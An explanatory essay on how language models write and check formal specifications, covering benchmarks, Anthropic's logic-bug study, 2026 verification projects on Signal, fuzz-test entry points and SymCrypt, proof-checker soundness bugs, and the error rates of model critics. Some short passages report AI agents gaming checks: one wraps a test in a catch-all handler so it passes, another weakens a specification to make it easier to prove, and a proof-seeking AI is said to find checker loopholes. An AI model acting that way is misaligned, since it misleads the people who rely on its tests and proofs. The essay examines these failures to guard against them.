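Huang and colleagues define soundness and completeness relative to the program and say that their score can't recover an intention that isn't in the code. As in Spec-Harness, whatever the program does counts as correct, including its bugs.

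### When the score depends on a prover

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. For each problem, the models received the English description and a working program, and were asked to write a specification in Rocq.

They then tested the specifications on known inputs and outputs. For each correct output, a language model had to prove in Rocq that the specification accepts it. They also made ten wrong outputs per problem by running mutants of the working program. If the language model could prove that the specification accepts any of these, the specification failed. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote 46 specifications that passed (28%), while DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote two that passed.

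These numbers don't measure how many of the specifications were good, because the score also depends on the model that attempts the proofs. Experts had written and reviewed reference specifications for all 164 problems. When Yang and colleagues put those through the tests with correct outputs, the best prover, again Gemini, completed the proofs for only 50 of them, so with that prover the experts' specifications couldn't have scored above 30%.

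A weak specification can also pass by mistake. For each wrong output, a model first judges whether the specification accepts it. If the model judges that it doesn't, nobody attempts a proof, so a misjudgment can go undetected. The scores are probably better for ranking models than for estimating how often a model gets a specification right.

### Logic bugs with and without the rule

In the experiments so far, a model may score low because it struggles with notation or proofs rather than with finding the property. A study by Anthropic comes closer to separating these causes because it ran the same model on the same code with and without the property.

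Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as a conflict between how software behaves and its invariants, the implicit rules for how it should work. Most automatic tools look for crashes and memory errors, and a logic bug may cause neither.

Here is an invented example. A picture is 10 pixels wide and each pixel takes one bit, so a row takes 10 bits and needs 2 bytes. A program divides 10 by 8, rounds down, and stores 1 byte per row. Every row loses its last two pixels, but nothing crashes. The program has broken this invariant:

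> 8 × bytes per row ≥ pixels per row × bits per pixel.

Someone who knows the invariant can go straight to the division and try a width of 10, but without it they have to notice that this particular division should round up.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes the experiment's benchmark, which had 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in SQLite, a database, and eight were in image-png, a library for reading and writing images. The other four were in zstd and Brotli, which compress data.

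Claude Mythos 5 received the code as it was before the repair. In the blind trials it got nothing else. In the informed trials the researchers also gave it the invariant that the bug violates. They tried four methods:

- In agentic code review, the model examines the code as an agent and looks for mistakes.
- In informal correctness proofs, it argues that the code is right, without a proof checker.
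- In fuzzing, the model assists a program that varies inputs automatically.
- In symbolic execution, an engine treats the inputs as unknowns and solves for values that would produce a chosen behavior, with the model directing it.

The model had three runs per bug with each method, and a bug counted as found if any run succeeded:

| Method | Bugs found blind | Bugs found with the invariant |
|---|---|---|
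| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 |

In the informed trial of symbolic execution, the model identified 13 bugs by reading the code, but the engine confirmed only two of them. The specialized tools added little to what the model could do by reading.

The difference between the two columns measures the effect of not knowing the property, because everything else stayed the same, including the model, the code, the number of runs and the grading. Blind code review missed ten bugs, and when given the invariant, it found at least nine of them. So the model could understand the code and construct an input that triggered the bug, but in the blind trials it hadn't worked out which property to test.

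However, a database has thousands of invariants, and the researchers supplied the one they knew was broken, which told the model where to look and that there was something to find. A fairer test might give the model a list of 50 invariants that the program should satisfy, only one of which it violates. If the model still found 20 bugs, the benefit would have come from having the rule itself. If it found only 14, much of the benefit would have come from knowing which rule to check.

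### How far to trust the comparison

With only 21 bugs, each one changes a score by almost five percentage points, so the difference between 11 and 8 is too small to show that code review is better than informal proofs. The effect of the invariant is clearer. On the least favorable reading of the results, code review found ten bugs only with the invariant and one only without it. If the invariant made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in 85 experiments. This calculation assumes the bugs are independent, which they may not be, since 17 of the 21 came from two projects. The benchmark is also weak evidence about other kinds of software, such as programs whose rules depend on what a business or its customers expect.

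A submitted input counted only if the repaired and unrepaired versions of the program gave different results on it, so nobody had to judge the model's explanation. The researchers assumed that a successful input came from correct reasoning about the invariant. That might sometimes be false, because the model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and one might trigger the bug by luck. But fuzzing found no bugs in the blind trials and only one in the informed trials, which suggests that lucky hits are rare.

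Memorization is a more serious problem. A model that remembers a published bug report probably remembers which rule the bug broke, so its trial isn't really blind. To test for this, the researchers asked each model about the 21 bugs without showing it any code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 recalled none. Sonnet 5 claimed to recall three, but it claimed to recall invented bugs about as often. Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed up to 2024, and at most one of the eleven disclosed later.

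The researchers also ran blind code review with nine models. The number of bugs found rose from 1 for Sonnet 4.5 to 5 for Opus 4.5 and 15 for Claude Mythos 5.2. Nine of the bugs were ones that no model had recognized in the memory test, so we can count those separately:

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found among the 9 bugs no model recognized | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Found among the other 12 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

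Newer models also did better on the nine unrecognized bugs, so memory doesn't explain all of the improvement. Mythos 5.2 found 56% of these nine and 83% of the other twelve. Memory may account for part of that difference, but the twelve may also be easier, since Opus 4.5 did better on them too and it recalled no bugs. However, a model that can't recall a bug when asked might still recognize it on seeing the code, and the memory test wouldn't detect that.

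If memory did help in the blind trials, the model would have found fewer than 11 bugs blind without it, so the experiment underestimates how much knowing the invariant helps.

The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. While looking for the 21 known bugs, the models also reported others in the old versions of the programs, and 316 of these remained after a language model checked the findings and removed duplicates. According to Anthropic, developers had already fixed or knew about 189 of the 316, which is good independent evidence that those bugs are real. For the other 127, the language model's check was the only confirmation until the developers could examine them.

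### Security rules that people had already stated

Anthropic also tried code review and informal proofs on current software and found serious new bugs. For some of them, the rule was familiar:

| Software | Rule | What the bug allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra, the part of a chip that the rest of the system relies on to start securely | Only verified firmware runs. | Unverified firmware could run after an update. |
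| Rust compiler | Code in the safe part of the language never accesses memory that the program has freed. | The compiler accepted a safe program that did. |
| macOS | An ordinary user can't gain full control of the machine. | A local user could take ownership of certain files and then gain full control. |

Help Net Security reports that informal proofs also exposed more than 100 bugs in the Linux eBPF verifier, which checks whether a program is safe to run inside the kernel.

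Rust's designers have promised for years that safe code will not access freed memory, so a model reviewing the Rust compiler doesn't have to discover that rule. It still has to work out for itself what the rule requires of a particular function deep inside the compiler, which is hard and valuable. Because the general rule is public, this task is closer to the informed trials than to the blind ones.

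The researchers concluded that recent models can find logic bugs without human guidance or specialized tools, but said that "forming the hypothesis given only the source code" remains a challenge.

### Inferring properties from names and documentation

In an earlier project, *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that can use everything programmers wrote about their code, including documentation, comments, function names and type annotations. The agent proposes properties that a Python package's code should have and tests them on random inputs. If a test fails, the agent considers whether the code or the property is wrong before it writes a report.

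The properties are often simple. For a function that splits a dictionary into pieces, the agent proposed that joining the pieces should give back the original. The function failed this test because it returned the first piece repeatedly. For NumPy, a widely used numerical library, the agent tested random numbers from the Wald distribution, which should always be positive. Some were negative because of a rounding problem, and NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix.

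Maaz and colleagues ran the agent on more than 100 popular packages with Claude Opus 4.1 and got 984 bug reports. Of the 50 they chose to review by hand, 56% described valid bugs, and 32% described valid bugs that they would also report to the maintainers. They then had the model score all the reports. Among the top-scoring reports they reviewed, 86% were valid and 81% were also worth reporting. Ranking makes the output much more usable, though it may hide real bugs that score badly.

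A failed test doesn't show whether the code or the property is wrong. The agent proposed a seemingly indisputable property, that python-dateutil's Easter function should always return a Sunday. For some years, the function returned another day when set to the Julian calendar, but the maintainers said this was intended. In 2024, for example, Orthodox Easter fell on 5 May, which is 22 April in the Julian calendar. Python treats 22 April 2024 as a date in the modern calendar, where it was a Monday. Maaz and colleagues conclude that when code depends on an unstated assumption like this, only its maintainers can decide which property is right.

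A test can also pass when the code has a bug. In one run, the agent's test passed because the agent had wrapped it in code that caught every error. When the agent reviewed its work and removed the wrapper, the test failed and exposed the bug.

### Recovering a property and inventing one

These experiments all test whether a model can recover a property that somebody already knew or that the material implied. The original methods in *POSTCONDBENCH* contain the behavior that the postconditions should describe. In Anthropic's benchmark, developers had understood each broken rule well enough to repair the code. The Python agent drew on documentation, names and published mathematics.

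Recovery can still yield properties that a program's authors never considered. The rule about the Wald distribution comes from probability theory, and a model that knows the rule can apply it to any library. A model that has read about timing attacks could suggest that every run of a new cryptographic program should take the same time. Once somebody has discovered a property, models may be very good at noticing where else it is needed. This would help with omitted cases, which are common.

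Reading existing documents and code helps less when the property isn't in them. No document defines when two lines of text look aligned. The code around an AI agent shows which files the agent can change, but not why a user would object to a change. In the 1990s, a model that read all the software of a statistical office might have recovered rules such as "don't publish a figure based on fewer than three people", but it wouldn't have found differential privacy, because nobody had thought of it yet.

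An experiment on invention would also be hard to grade. The studies above compare answers with a working program, a repair or a maintainer's opinion, but a new definition has none of these to match. Researchers could give a model Dalenius's goal and Dwork's objection to it, and see whether the model produces something like differential privacy. They would have to train the model only on text written before 2006, because the training data of today's models includes the answer. If the model produced a different definition, experts would have to try to break it, which can take years, as it did with k-anonymity.

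## Verification projects of 2026: where their properties came from

In the largest verification projects of 2026, AI systems wrote millions of lines of proof, but they didn't have to invent the properties they proved. Three projects from that autumn got their properties from different places:

| | AlphaProof Code | Anthropic and Theorem | Aeneas and SymCrypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Core of Signal's encryption library | 123 open-source libraries | Part of Microsoft's cryptographic library |
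| Form of the code | Machine code for Arm processors | Machine code for RISC-V processors | Rust source code |
| Property | Messages stay secret and authentic, and stolen keys do limited damage | The program exits normally | The code computes what the standard prescribes |
| Source of the property | Signal's security goals and earlier research | Existing fuzz tests | Published standards |
| Size | 6.5 million lines of Lean | 180 million lines of Rocq proof | 237,000 lines of Lean |

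### Signal's security goals

Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents for formal verification, on 10 November 2026. DeepMind first applied it to libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that researchers and several language models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and that human experts reviewed every one. Agents based on DeepMind's Gemini Carbon model then wrote the proofs.

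Suppose Ann and Ben exchange messages all week, and on Wednesday a thief copies the keys from Ann's phone. In plain words, the goals are:

- Until the theft, only Ann and Ben can read their messages.
- Until the theft, if Ben's phone accepts a message as Ann's, then Ann's phone sent it.
- The stolen keys don't let the thief read Tuesday's messages.
- Once the thief has lost access and the phones have exchanged fresh secrets, he can't read new messages either.

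For the third goal, the phones compute each key from the one before, using a function f that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse:

> k₂ = f(k₁), k₃ = f(k₂), k₄ = f(k₃), …

A thief who has k₃ can compute k₄ and every later key in the chain, but not k₂. To meet the fourth goal, the phones regularly mix a new secret into the chain, so that the thief can't compute the keys that follow.

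Both goals need conditions before anyone can prove them. A message may arrive late, so Ann's phone has to keep its key until it arrives. If the thief copies that key on Wednesday, he can read the message Ben sent on Tuesday. The provable version therefore protects only messages whose keys the phone has already deleted. The fourth goal fails if the thief keeps his access. Libnanews notes that Signal's documentation treats this as a separate case.

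Cryptographers had worked out conditions like these well before DeepMind began. In 2016, the founder of Symbolic Software (2026) used ProVerif, an automatic protocol checker, to analyze a model similar to Signal's protocol. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs about the core of SPQR, a newer part of Signal's code. These proofs run again whenever an engineer changes the code. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, DeepMind's researchers acknowledged that Signal's own earlier verification work helped them work faster.

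DeepMind's proofs cover the machine instructions that a processor executes, whereas the earlier proofs covered models of the protocol or small parts of the code. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that about 1.2 million lines of Lean contain the reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million connect that reasoning to the individual instructions. Covering the instructions should rule out faults like the one in HashiCorp Raft, where a proof covered the design but programmers departed from it in the code.

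### What remains to trust in the Signal proof

The 6.5 million lines depend on about 26,000 that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the machine works. At ten lines a minute for eight hours a day, a person could read those in under six days but would need almost four years to read everything. Judging whether the 26,000 lines are right takes longer than reading them but is feasible.

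The proof also assumes that the low-level cryptography works. For example, it can assume that nobody can reverse f, without examining the code that computes f. Some guarantees depend on conditions a user might not expect. According to Libnanews, Signal's method for starting a conversation should keep messages secret even from someone with a quantum computer, but authentication still depends on conventional cryptography, which such a computer might break.

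The result also doesn't cover the whole app. Tom's Hardware points out that this sort of proof probably wouldn't detect added code that copied a user's messages. ETV Bharat goes too far when it claims in its headline that the project proved WhatsApp's encryption works too. Said and Morio had found undocumented differences between WhatsApp's version of the protocol and Signal's.

DeepMind's researchers also had agents audit the finished development and mark about 1% of the codebase for people to look at. Lean checks every proof step, so it did no harm if the agents missed a strange one. They could also have missed a strange definition in a specification that changed what the theorem means, but the experts reviewed the specifications anyway.

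The researchers also took two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed long ago and put them back into a copy of the code. Both times, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is better evidence than a failed proof, which may mean only that the prover didn't find a proof that exists. These bugs were also already known to matter, which avoids the main problem with mutation testing, that a change to the code may be harmless. But two bugs are a small sample, and a specification that could detect only half of all such bugs would still detect both of these about a quarter of the time.

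Most of the team's effort went into specifications. Tom's Hardware quotes the researchers as writing, "Once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove." They also found that writing specifications against real code stress-tested the published research. We would expect this if papers assume that messages arrive in order and keys are deleted on time, which doesn't always happen on real phones.

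### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that fuzzes open-source software and reports any crash. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that passes arbitrary bytes to a library function, such as one that opens images.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents a collaboration with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude turned such tests into specifications and proved them. The project covered 239 entry points. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the guarantee, which is roughly:

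> For every input x smaller than 64 MB, the program run on x exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

A fuzzer tests this statement one input at a time, so it can't cover every input. Testing all 2⁸⁰ (about 1.2 × 10²⁴) ten-byte inputs at a million a second would take about 38 billion years. Claude found hundreds of bugs that testing had missed, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of nearly 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude also repaired bugs and proved the guarantee for the repaired programs. A typical proof ran to about 600,000 lines, but Rocq checked the proofs, so nobody had to read them.

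The property was available because it is nearly the same for every program. A machine can detect a crash without a description of what the library is for. Developers had also done some of the specifying when they wrote the fuzz tests, by choosing which functions to expose to arbitrary input and how to call them.

For the same reason, the property leaves out most of what users want from a library. A decoder that returns a black square for every picture would satisfy it, as would the invented program from the previous section that loses the last two pixels of every row, as long as it never reads or writes outside its memory. The theorem about lean-zip guaranteed that people would get their data back but didn't cover files that an attacker had made by hand. People who rely on a compression library need both that guarantee and a no-crash property, which covers such files but would accept a decompressor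 that returns nothing.

A programmer can write a stronger property into a fuzz test. Suppose the entry point compresses x, decompresses the result, and asserts that the output equals x. Since the guarantee excludes failed assertions, a proof would also establish that decompression recovers x. The theorem's strength depends on what the programmer asserted, perhaps years earlier and for another purpose.

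Anthropic's proofs apply to machine code, so they don't depend on the compiler. They cover only programs that contain all their supporting libraries in one file, which helps because a fault like the one in Lean's runtime would be inside the verified program. But the programs are single-threaded, and the proofs rely on models of Linux and RISC-V processors. Most people run these libraries on Intel or Arm processors, for which a compiler produces different instructions. A bug that Claude finds in the source code probably affects those processors too, but the proof that no bugs remain doesn't automatically apply to them. According to RBC-Ukraine, Anthropic stresses that verified software can still contain errors and that each guarantee holds only for the stated property, inputs and assumptions.

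### Transcribing a published standard

SymCrypt is the main cryptographic library in Windows, and Microsoft is gradually rewriting it in Rust. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified parts of the new code and some experimental additions. Their specifications come from published standards, such as the one for ML-KEM, the quantum-resistant method also involved in the libcrux dispute.

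Ho and colleagues treat the standard as the source of truth and copy it into Lean line by line where they can, so a reviewer can compare the two texts side by side. If the standard describes a calculation with a loop, the specification has the same loop, even if a shorter formula would make the proof easier. For ML-KEM, the standard has 3,628 lines of text and the specification has 308 lines of Lean. The proofs about the code, which nobody needs to review, have 25,389 lines.

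Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* lists reasons why the code looks very different from the standard, including bit manipulations, special processor instructions and support for many kinds of machine. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust into Lean, and agents then prove that the translation computes what the specification prescribes.

To do this, the agents write many intermediate specifications. One function in ML-KEM, for example, calculates remainders on division by 3329, and its specification is:

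> If x < 2 × 3329, the function returns the remainder of x divided by 3329.

Nobody has to trust this statement. If an agent had claimed only that the result is less than 3329, the proof about the function that calls this one would probably have failed, because that function needs the actual remainder. Each intermediate specification has to be strong enough for the code that uses it. The outermost specifications have no caller inside the proof that would reveal a weakness, so people have to review them.

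Ho and colleagues also test each specification by running it on the official examples, which give the correct output for particular inputs. This would probably have exposed the error in the libcrux specification that expanded 0 to 104. They also prove mathematical facts that the standards mention only informally or give as bounds. For instance, decryption in ML-KEM can fail by chance, and they prove that the probability is as small as the standard claims.

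The standard didn't supply every property they needed. SHA-3, a hash function, turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and its standard defines the fingerprint only for data that arrives all at once. SymCrypt also accepts data in pieces. Ho and colleagues therefore added a record of every byte received so far, which exists only in the proof, and used it to state what the code should do. For pieces a₁ to aₙ, the requirement amounts to:

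> final result = SHA-3(a₁ followed by a₂ … followed by aₙ).

Anyone would agree with this once they saw it, but somebody had to notice that the standard hadn't covered it.

The trusted base includes the Rust compiler, the tools that translate Rust into Lean, and descriptions of special processor instructions, where one of the libcrux errors had been. Ho and colleagues described 122 of these instructions in ordinary code that they could compare with real processors, and accepted another 11 as axioms. They don't prove that the verified code resists timing attacks, but programmers wrote it with that aim, and Microsoft checks the compiled programs for known kinds of leak by fuzzing and symbolic execution.

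Apple has also verified implementations of published standards. According to CyberScoop, Apple's team combined proofs with ordinary testing because the available tools couldn't verify everything.

### What each source gives

The three sources differ in how close the property comes to what people want and in how easily somebody can check the formal version.

A standard is the easiest source to check a property against, because two people who disagree about the Lean specification can look at the standard's text. But code proved to conform to a standard will have any faults the standard has, as would have happened with the Wi-Fi standard that Vanhoef attacked. People use ML-KEM to get a secret key that an eavesdropper can't discover, and whether the standard calculation achieves that is a question for cryptographers.

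Fuzz tests need even less interpretation, and they exist for a huge range of software. The property they yield is valuable but narrow, because it covers one kind of failure that any program can have.

Research definitions come closest to the users' purpose. Ann might ask for one such property, "a thief can't read messages whose keys the phone has deleted." These definitions also take the most work to apply, because someone has to connect a definition written for an idealized protocol to a real program. Differential privacy is another research definition. Lean (2026) describes SampCert, a library that could start from that finished definition. Its code for adding random noise has a machine-checked proof in Lean, and Amazon uses the library in a commercial service.

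In all three projects, the property or the material it was based on existed before any AI began work. DeepMind's agents helped write the formal statements and Claude converted the tests, but people had already decided what counted as success. An engineer who wanted to prove that an AI agent stays within its authorized scope would have no standard or accepted definition to work from. She could prove that the agent's software never crashes, but it could still delete the wrong files.

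### Proofcraft's warning

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein worked on the seL4 proof and now run the company Proofcraft. According to Inc. Russia, they warn that developers may get a false sense of security when AI writes specifications.

Here is an invented example of how that could happen. A team asks an agent to verify its payment service, and the agent writes both the specification and the proof. The specification requires that a transfer never change the total amount of money in all the accounts, and the proof checker accepts the proof. Then Ann transfers −50 euros to Ben, which moves 50 euros from his account to hers without changing the total. The team would probably have tested negative amounts if nobody had told them that the service was verified.

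An agent may also end up with a bad specification because it is easier to prove, as happened with Houdini's preconditions in the Spec-Harness study.

The developers' working methods partly address the warning. Experts reviewed every specification in DeepMind's project. Ho and colleagues don't let agents change specifications, axioms or the program while working on a proof. An agent can propose a correction to a specification, but a person has to approve it, so the agent can't finish the proof by quietly weakening the theorem. People also review the main theorems before the agents start on the expensive proofs.

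These methods worked on cryptography, where experts know what the theorems ought to say. The payment company may not employ anyone who can read Lean. Ilya Sergey, now chief scientist of the verification startup &Truth, compares verification to the calculations engineers do before building a bridge. The comparison is fair when somebody knows what the bridge has to carry, but for most business software nobody has written down the equivalent requirements. The journalist Cade Metz also observes that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application. Andronick and Klein's warning therefore applies most strongly to ordinary software, for which proofs are about to become easy to produce.

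### What the projects can't show without a comparison

DeepMind says its verification took four weeks and that such a task has historically taken expert teams years. We can't tell how much of the saving came from the agents, because no second team verified the same code without AI, the researchers could build on Signal's earlier work, and DeepMind hasn't disclosed what the project cost.

Inc. Russia reports a more direct comparison. A university researcher and her colleagues built an AI tool that completed a verification project on Signal's protocol in half a day for under $500. Three specialists had earlier needed five months. But the specialists may have spent part of that time working out what to prove, while the tool may have received the finished statement. If so, the comparison exaggerates what the tool saved.

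Ho and colleagues decline to estimate their productivity gain because their tools and agents kept changing. They mention that one part of ML-KEM took them about six months at first, while an agent can now write and verify another whole algorithm in about a week, with a few days of human review. Better tools, better models and the team's own experience could all have contributed to the difference.

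A project that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. DeepMind's researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal they verified. The code may be very good, or the specification may have permitted a fault nobody has thought of. The two reintroduced bugs make the second explanation less likely, but only for similar bugs.

Anthropic could separate such causes in the study of logic bugs in the previous section because it ran the same model with and without the broken rule, as Help Net Security described. Researchers could run a similar comparison for specifications by giving one group of experts drafts written by agents and having another group write their own, for the same library and with the same amount of time. They could then plant thirty faults in the code and count how many each specification rejects. If reviewing a plausible draft makes people less likely to notice what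 is missing, as Andronick and Klein's warning suggests, the first group's specifications should reject fewer faults.

Such an experiment would be most informative for software without a ready-made property. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that agents proved every theorem in a benchmark of Rust programs, at a median cost of about a dollar each. The company behind the paper also verifies customers' code, for which somebody has to write the specifications from scratch, and it doesn't yet know how much of its success on the benchmark will carry over to that work.

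## Why a model's approval differs from a checked proof

Google DeepMind's researchers used a proof checker to check their proofs about Signal, but they had experts review the specifications. Teams without such experts will probably ask a language model to approve their specifications. The model's approval is a judgment that may be wrong, whereas a proof checker applies fixed rules that anyone can apply again.

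### How a proof checker reaches its verdict

Using the clauses that define "ordered" in the sorting example, we can prove that [1,2,2] is ordered in three steps:

> [2] is ordered, because it has one element.
>
> [2,2] is ordered, because 2 ≤ 2 and [2] is ordered.
>
> [1,2,2] is ordered, because 1 ≤ 2 and [2,2] is ordered.

A proof checker compares each step of a proof with the clause it relies on. Proving that [3,1] is ordered would require a proof that 3 ≤ 1. No rule yields one, so the checker would reject the attempt.

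In Lean, a proof is one expression, with smaller proofs nested inside larger ones. The checker computes which statement the expression proves and compares it with the theorem. A theorem about every list needs more rules, such as induction, but the checker applies them just as mechanically.

The author's reputation and explanations don't affect the check. People rarely write proof expressions by hand. They use tactics, which are programs that search for a proof and build the expression. The Lean Language Reference explains that a bug in a tactic doesn't make Lean unsound, because the checker still examines what the tactic produced. The checker also examines what a language model produces, so if it rejects 999 of the model's 1,000 attempts and accepts one, the accepted proof is as good as a mathematician's.

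A rejection is less informative, because the theorem may be true even though this proof fails. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, call this "sound acceptance, not complete decision". They had Claude Opus 4.6 write programs for 189 tasks and then try to prove each program right or wrong. In 113 cases, which they recorded as undecided, the program passed every test but the model found neither proof in up to 50 attempts at each.

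### Bugs in proof checkers

A checker is a program and can have bugs. Lean's checker, called the kernel, is small enough for other people to write their own versions. The Lean Kernel Arena compares 36 versions, including ones in Rust, Haskell and COBOL, on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official checker gets all of them right, but its developers can fix any failure the tests reveal, so a perfect score is weak evidence that no undiscovered bugs remain.

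Separate versions help because their programmers tend to make different mistakes. Lean's developers point out that disagreements between two checkers expose bugs that neither would catch alone. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. That is often true, but six checkers in the arena accept the same invalid proof, although some appear to be variants of one another. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported a similar result for ordinary software. They had 27 programs written separately from one specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults were independent.

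A false proof can also pass two checkers by exploiting a different bug in each. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' explanation. Lean's checker failed to examine one part of a certain kind of definition. The main independent checker, nanoda, did examine that part, but a week-old version of it had an unrelated bug, and the false proof used both bugs. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its code for such definitions was ported from the official code.

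Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the report. They then looked for similar faults, and the release notes, *Lean 4.33.0* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026), list five bugs that could have made Lean accept a false theorem. Two of these bugs could also have caused invalid proofs to pass Comparator, the tool that checks whether a solver proved the theorem that was set, unless people also ran another checker.

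The fault may also lie outside the checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a very short, meaningless proof because of an error in a function that cuts up text. The company found the error while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped Patrick Hulin find an earlier bug in Lean's checker.

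An ordinary proof is very unlikely to trigger faults like these. Kumar's proof had to bypass the part of Lean that normally examines what people write. The Lean Language Reference therefore recommends stricter checks for proofs that may be malicious than for honest attempts. An AI system rewarded for accepted proofs may need the stricter checks even if nobody meant it to cheat, since it could find a loophole while searching for any proof that passes.

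*Lean4Lean* (2024) observes that such bugs are rare and generally occur where the developer never considered the error, so a checker can have missing cases too. But once someone fixes the checker, people can recheck old proofs to learn whether any depended on the bug. Checking all of Mathlib with the official checker takes about 34 minutes of processor time.

### What a model's approval covers

A language model that approves a specification has judged that the text looks right. It doesn't follow a fixed rule to reach that verdict, and irrelevant changes to the input can change the verdict. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two similar answers was better, then swapped their order, and its verdicts were consistent in only 65% of cases. Newer models may be more consistent, but a team that relies on one should measure this.

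An approval also covers only the cases the model considered. If a model approves the payment specification that let Ann take Ben's money, the approval doesn't show whether the model considered negative amounts and wrongly dismissed them or never considered them at all.

If the model instead reports a transfer of −50 euros as a problem, people can check that case without trusting the model. They can't check in the same way that it was right to report no problems. A critic is therefore most useful when it finds a problem, whereas a proof checker is most useful when it accepts a proof.

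### How accurate model reviewers are

*ProofPatch* (2026) measured how well a language model judges whether a Lean statement matches its informal source. The model gave a usable verdict on 1,487 statements and was right about 84.5% of them. It flagged 87% of the unfaithful ones. The published rates imply roughly these counts:

| | Model approves | Model flags |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful statements | 465 | 114 |
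| Unfaithful statements | 116 | 792 |

About a fifth of the statements the model approved were unfaithful. This is partly because about 61% of the statements in the collection were unfaithful. If only 20% had been unfaithful and the model had made errors at the same rates, about 4% of its approvals would have been wrong. The model also did much worse on harder material. It flagged 78 of 143 graduate-level statements, and only 40 of those flags were right.

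*ProofPatch* also tried flagging statements only on evidence that Lean's checker had confirmed. The strictest version flagged 47 statements, about 45 of them correctly. But even a broader version found only 8% of the unfaithful statements, so this evidence can support a review but not replace one. Showing the evidence to the model didn't make its verdicts more accurate, mostly because the model had already flagged the same statements.

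Critics that look harder for faults also tend to report more that aren't there. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*, tested reviewing agents on 174 code changes, each known to have introduced a bug. One agent, using GPT-5.2, read each change once. Another used the same model but had to look again for bugs it had missed. From the reported percentages, we can estimate what each produced:

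| | One reading | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|
| Known bugs found | 47 of 174 | 57 of 174 |
| Comments in total | about 1,320 | about 1,120 |
| Wrong or useless comments | about 216 | about 379 |

The repeated search found ten more bugs and made about 160 more useless comments. A programmer who has to read those comments may stop paying attention and leave the extra bugs unfixed. Both agents missed most of the bugs, which were probably harder to find than average because the projects had accepted all the changes that contained them. Another language model sorted the comments into useful and useless, so those counts are also estimates.

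OpenAI encountered the same trade-off in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that it trained to criticize code. People inserted bugs into code so that the critic had known faults to find. When the code instead contained mistakes a model had made naturally, evaluators preferred the critic's comments to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. But the critic sometimes described bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic found about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

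### From error rates to approved specifications

Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 specifications have a serious omission. A critic catches 80% of the omissions and wrongly flags 10% of the good specifications. It therefore approves 40 flawed specifications and 720 good ones, so 5.3% of the specifications it approves are flawed.

The company could require a second critic with the same error rates to approve each specification as well:

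| | One critic | Two independent critics | Two critics with the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed specifications approved | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| Good specifications approved | 720 | 648 | 720 |
| Share of approved specifications still flawed | 5.3% | 1.2% | 5.3% |

If the critics are independent, the second catches 80% of the omissions that the first missed. It catches none of them if it makes the same mistakes as the first, even though each specification now has two approvals. Real critics will usually be somewhere in between. For example, if the second critic catches ten of the 40 omissions and flags nothing else, 30 of the 750 specifications that both critics approved (4%) are flawed.

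We can't assume that models from different companies make independent errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) cites evidence that panels of different models reduce the bias of any single model, so a mixed panel is still better than asking one model twice.

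*Beyond Compilation* also notes that researchers can correct for a judge's error rates once they have measured them against human labels. In the example, the critic flags 160 flawed specifications and 80 good ones, or 24% of the total. Someone who knows the critic's error rates can work backwards:

> share of specifications with an omission = (24% − 10%) / (80% − 10%) = 20%.

This gives the number of flawed specifications but doesn't identify the 40 that the critic approved. The error rates may also go out of date, since judges trained on older models' output become less accurate on newer models' output.

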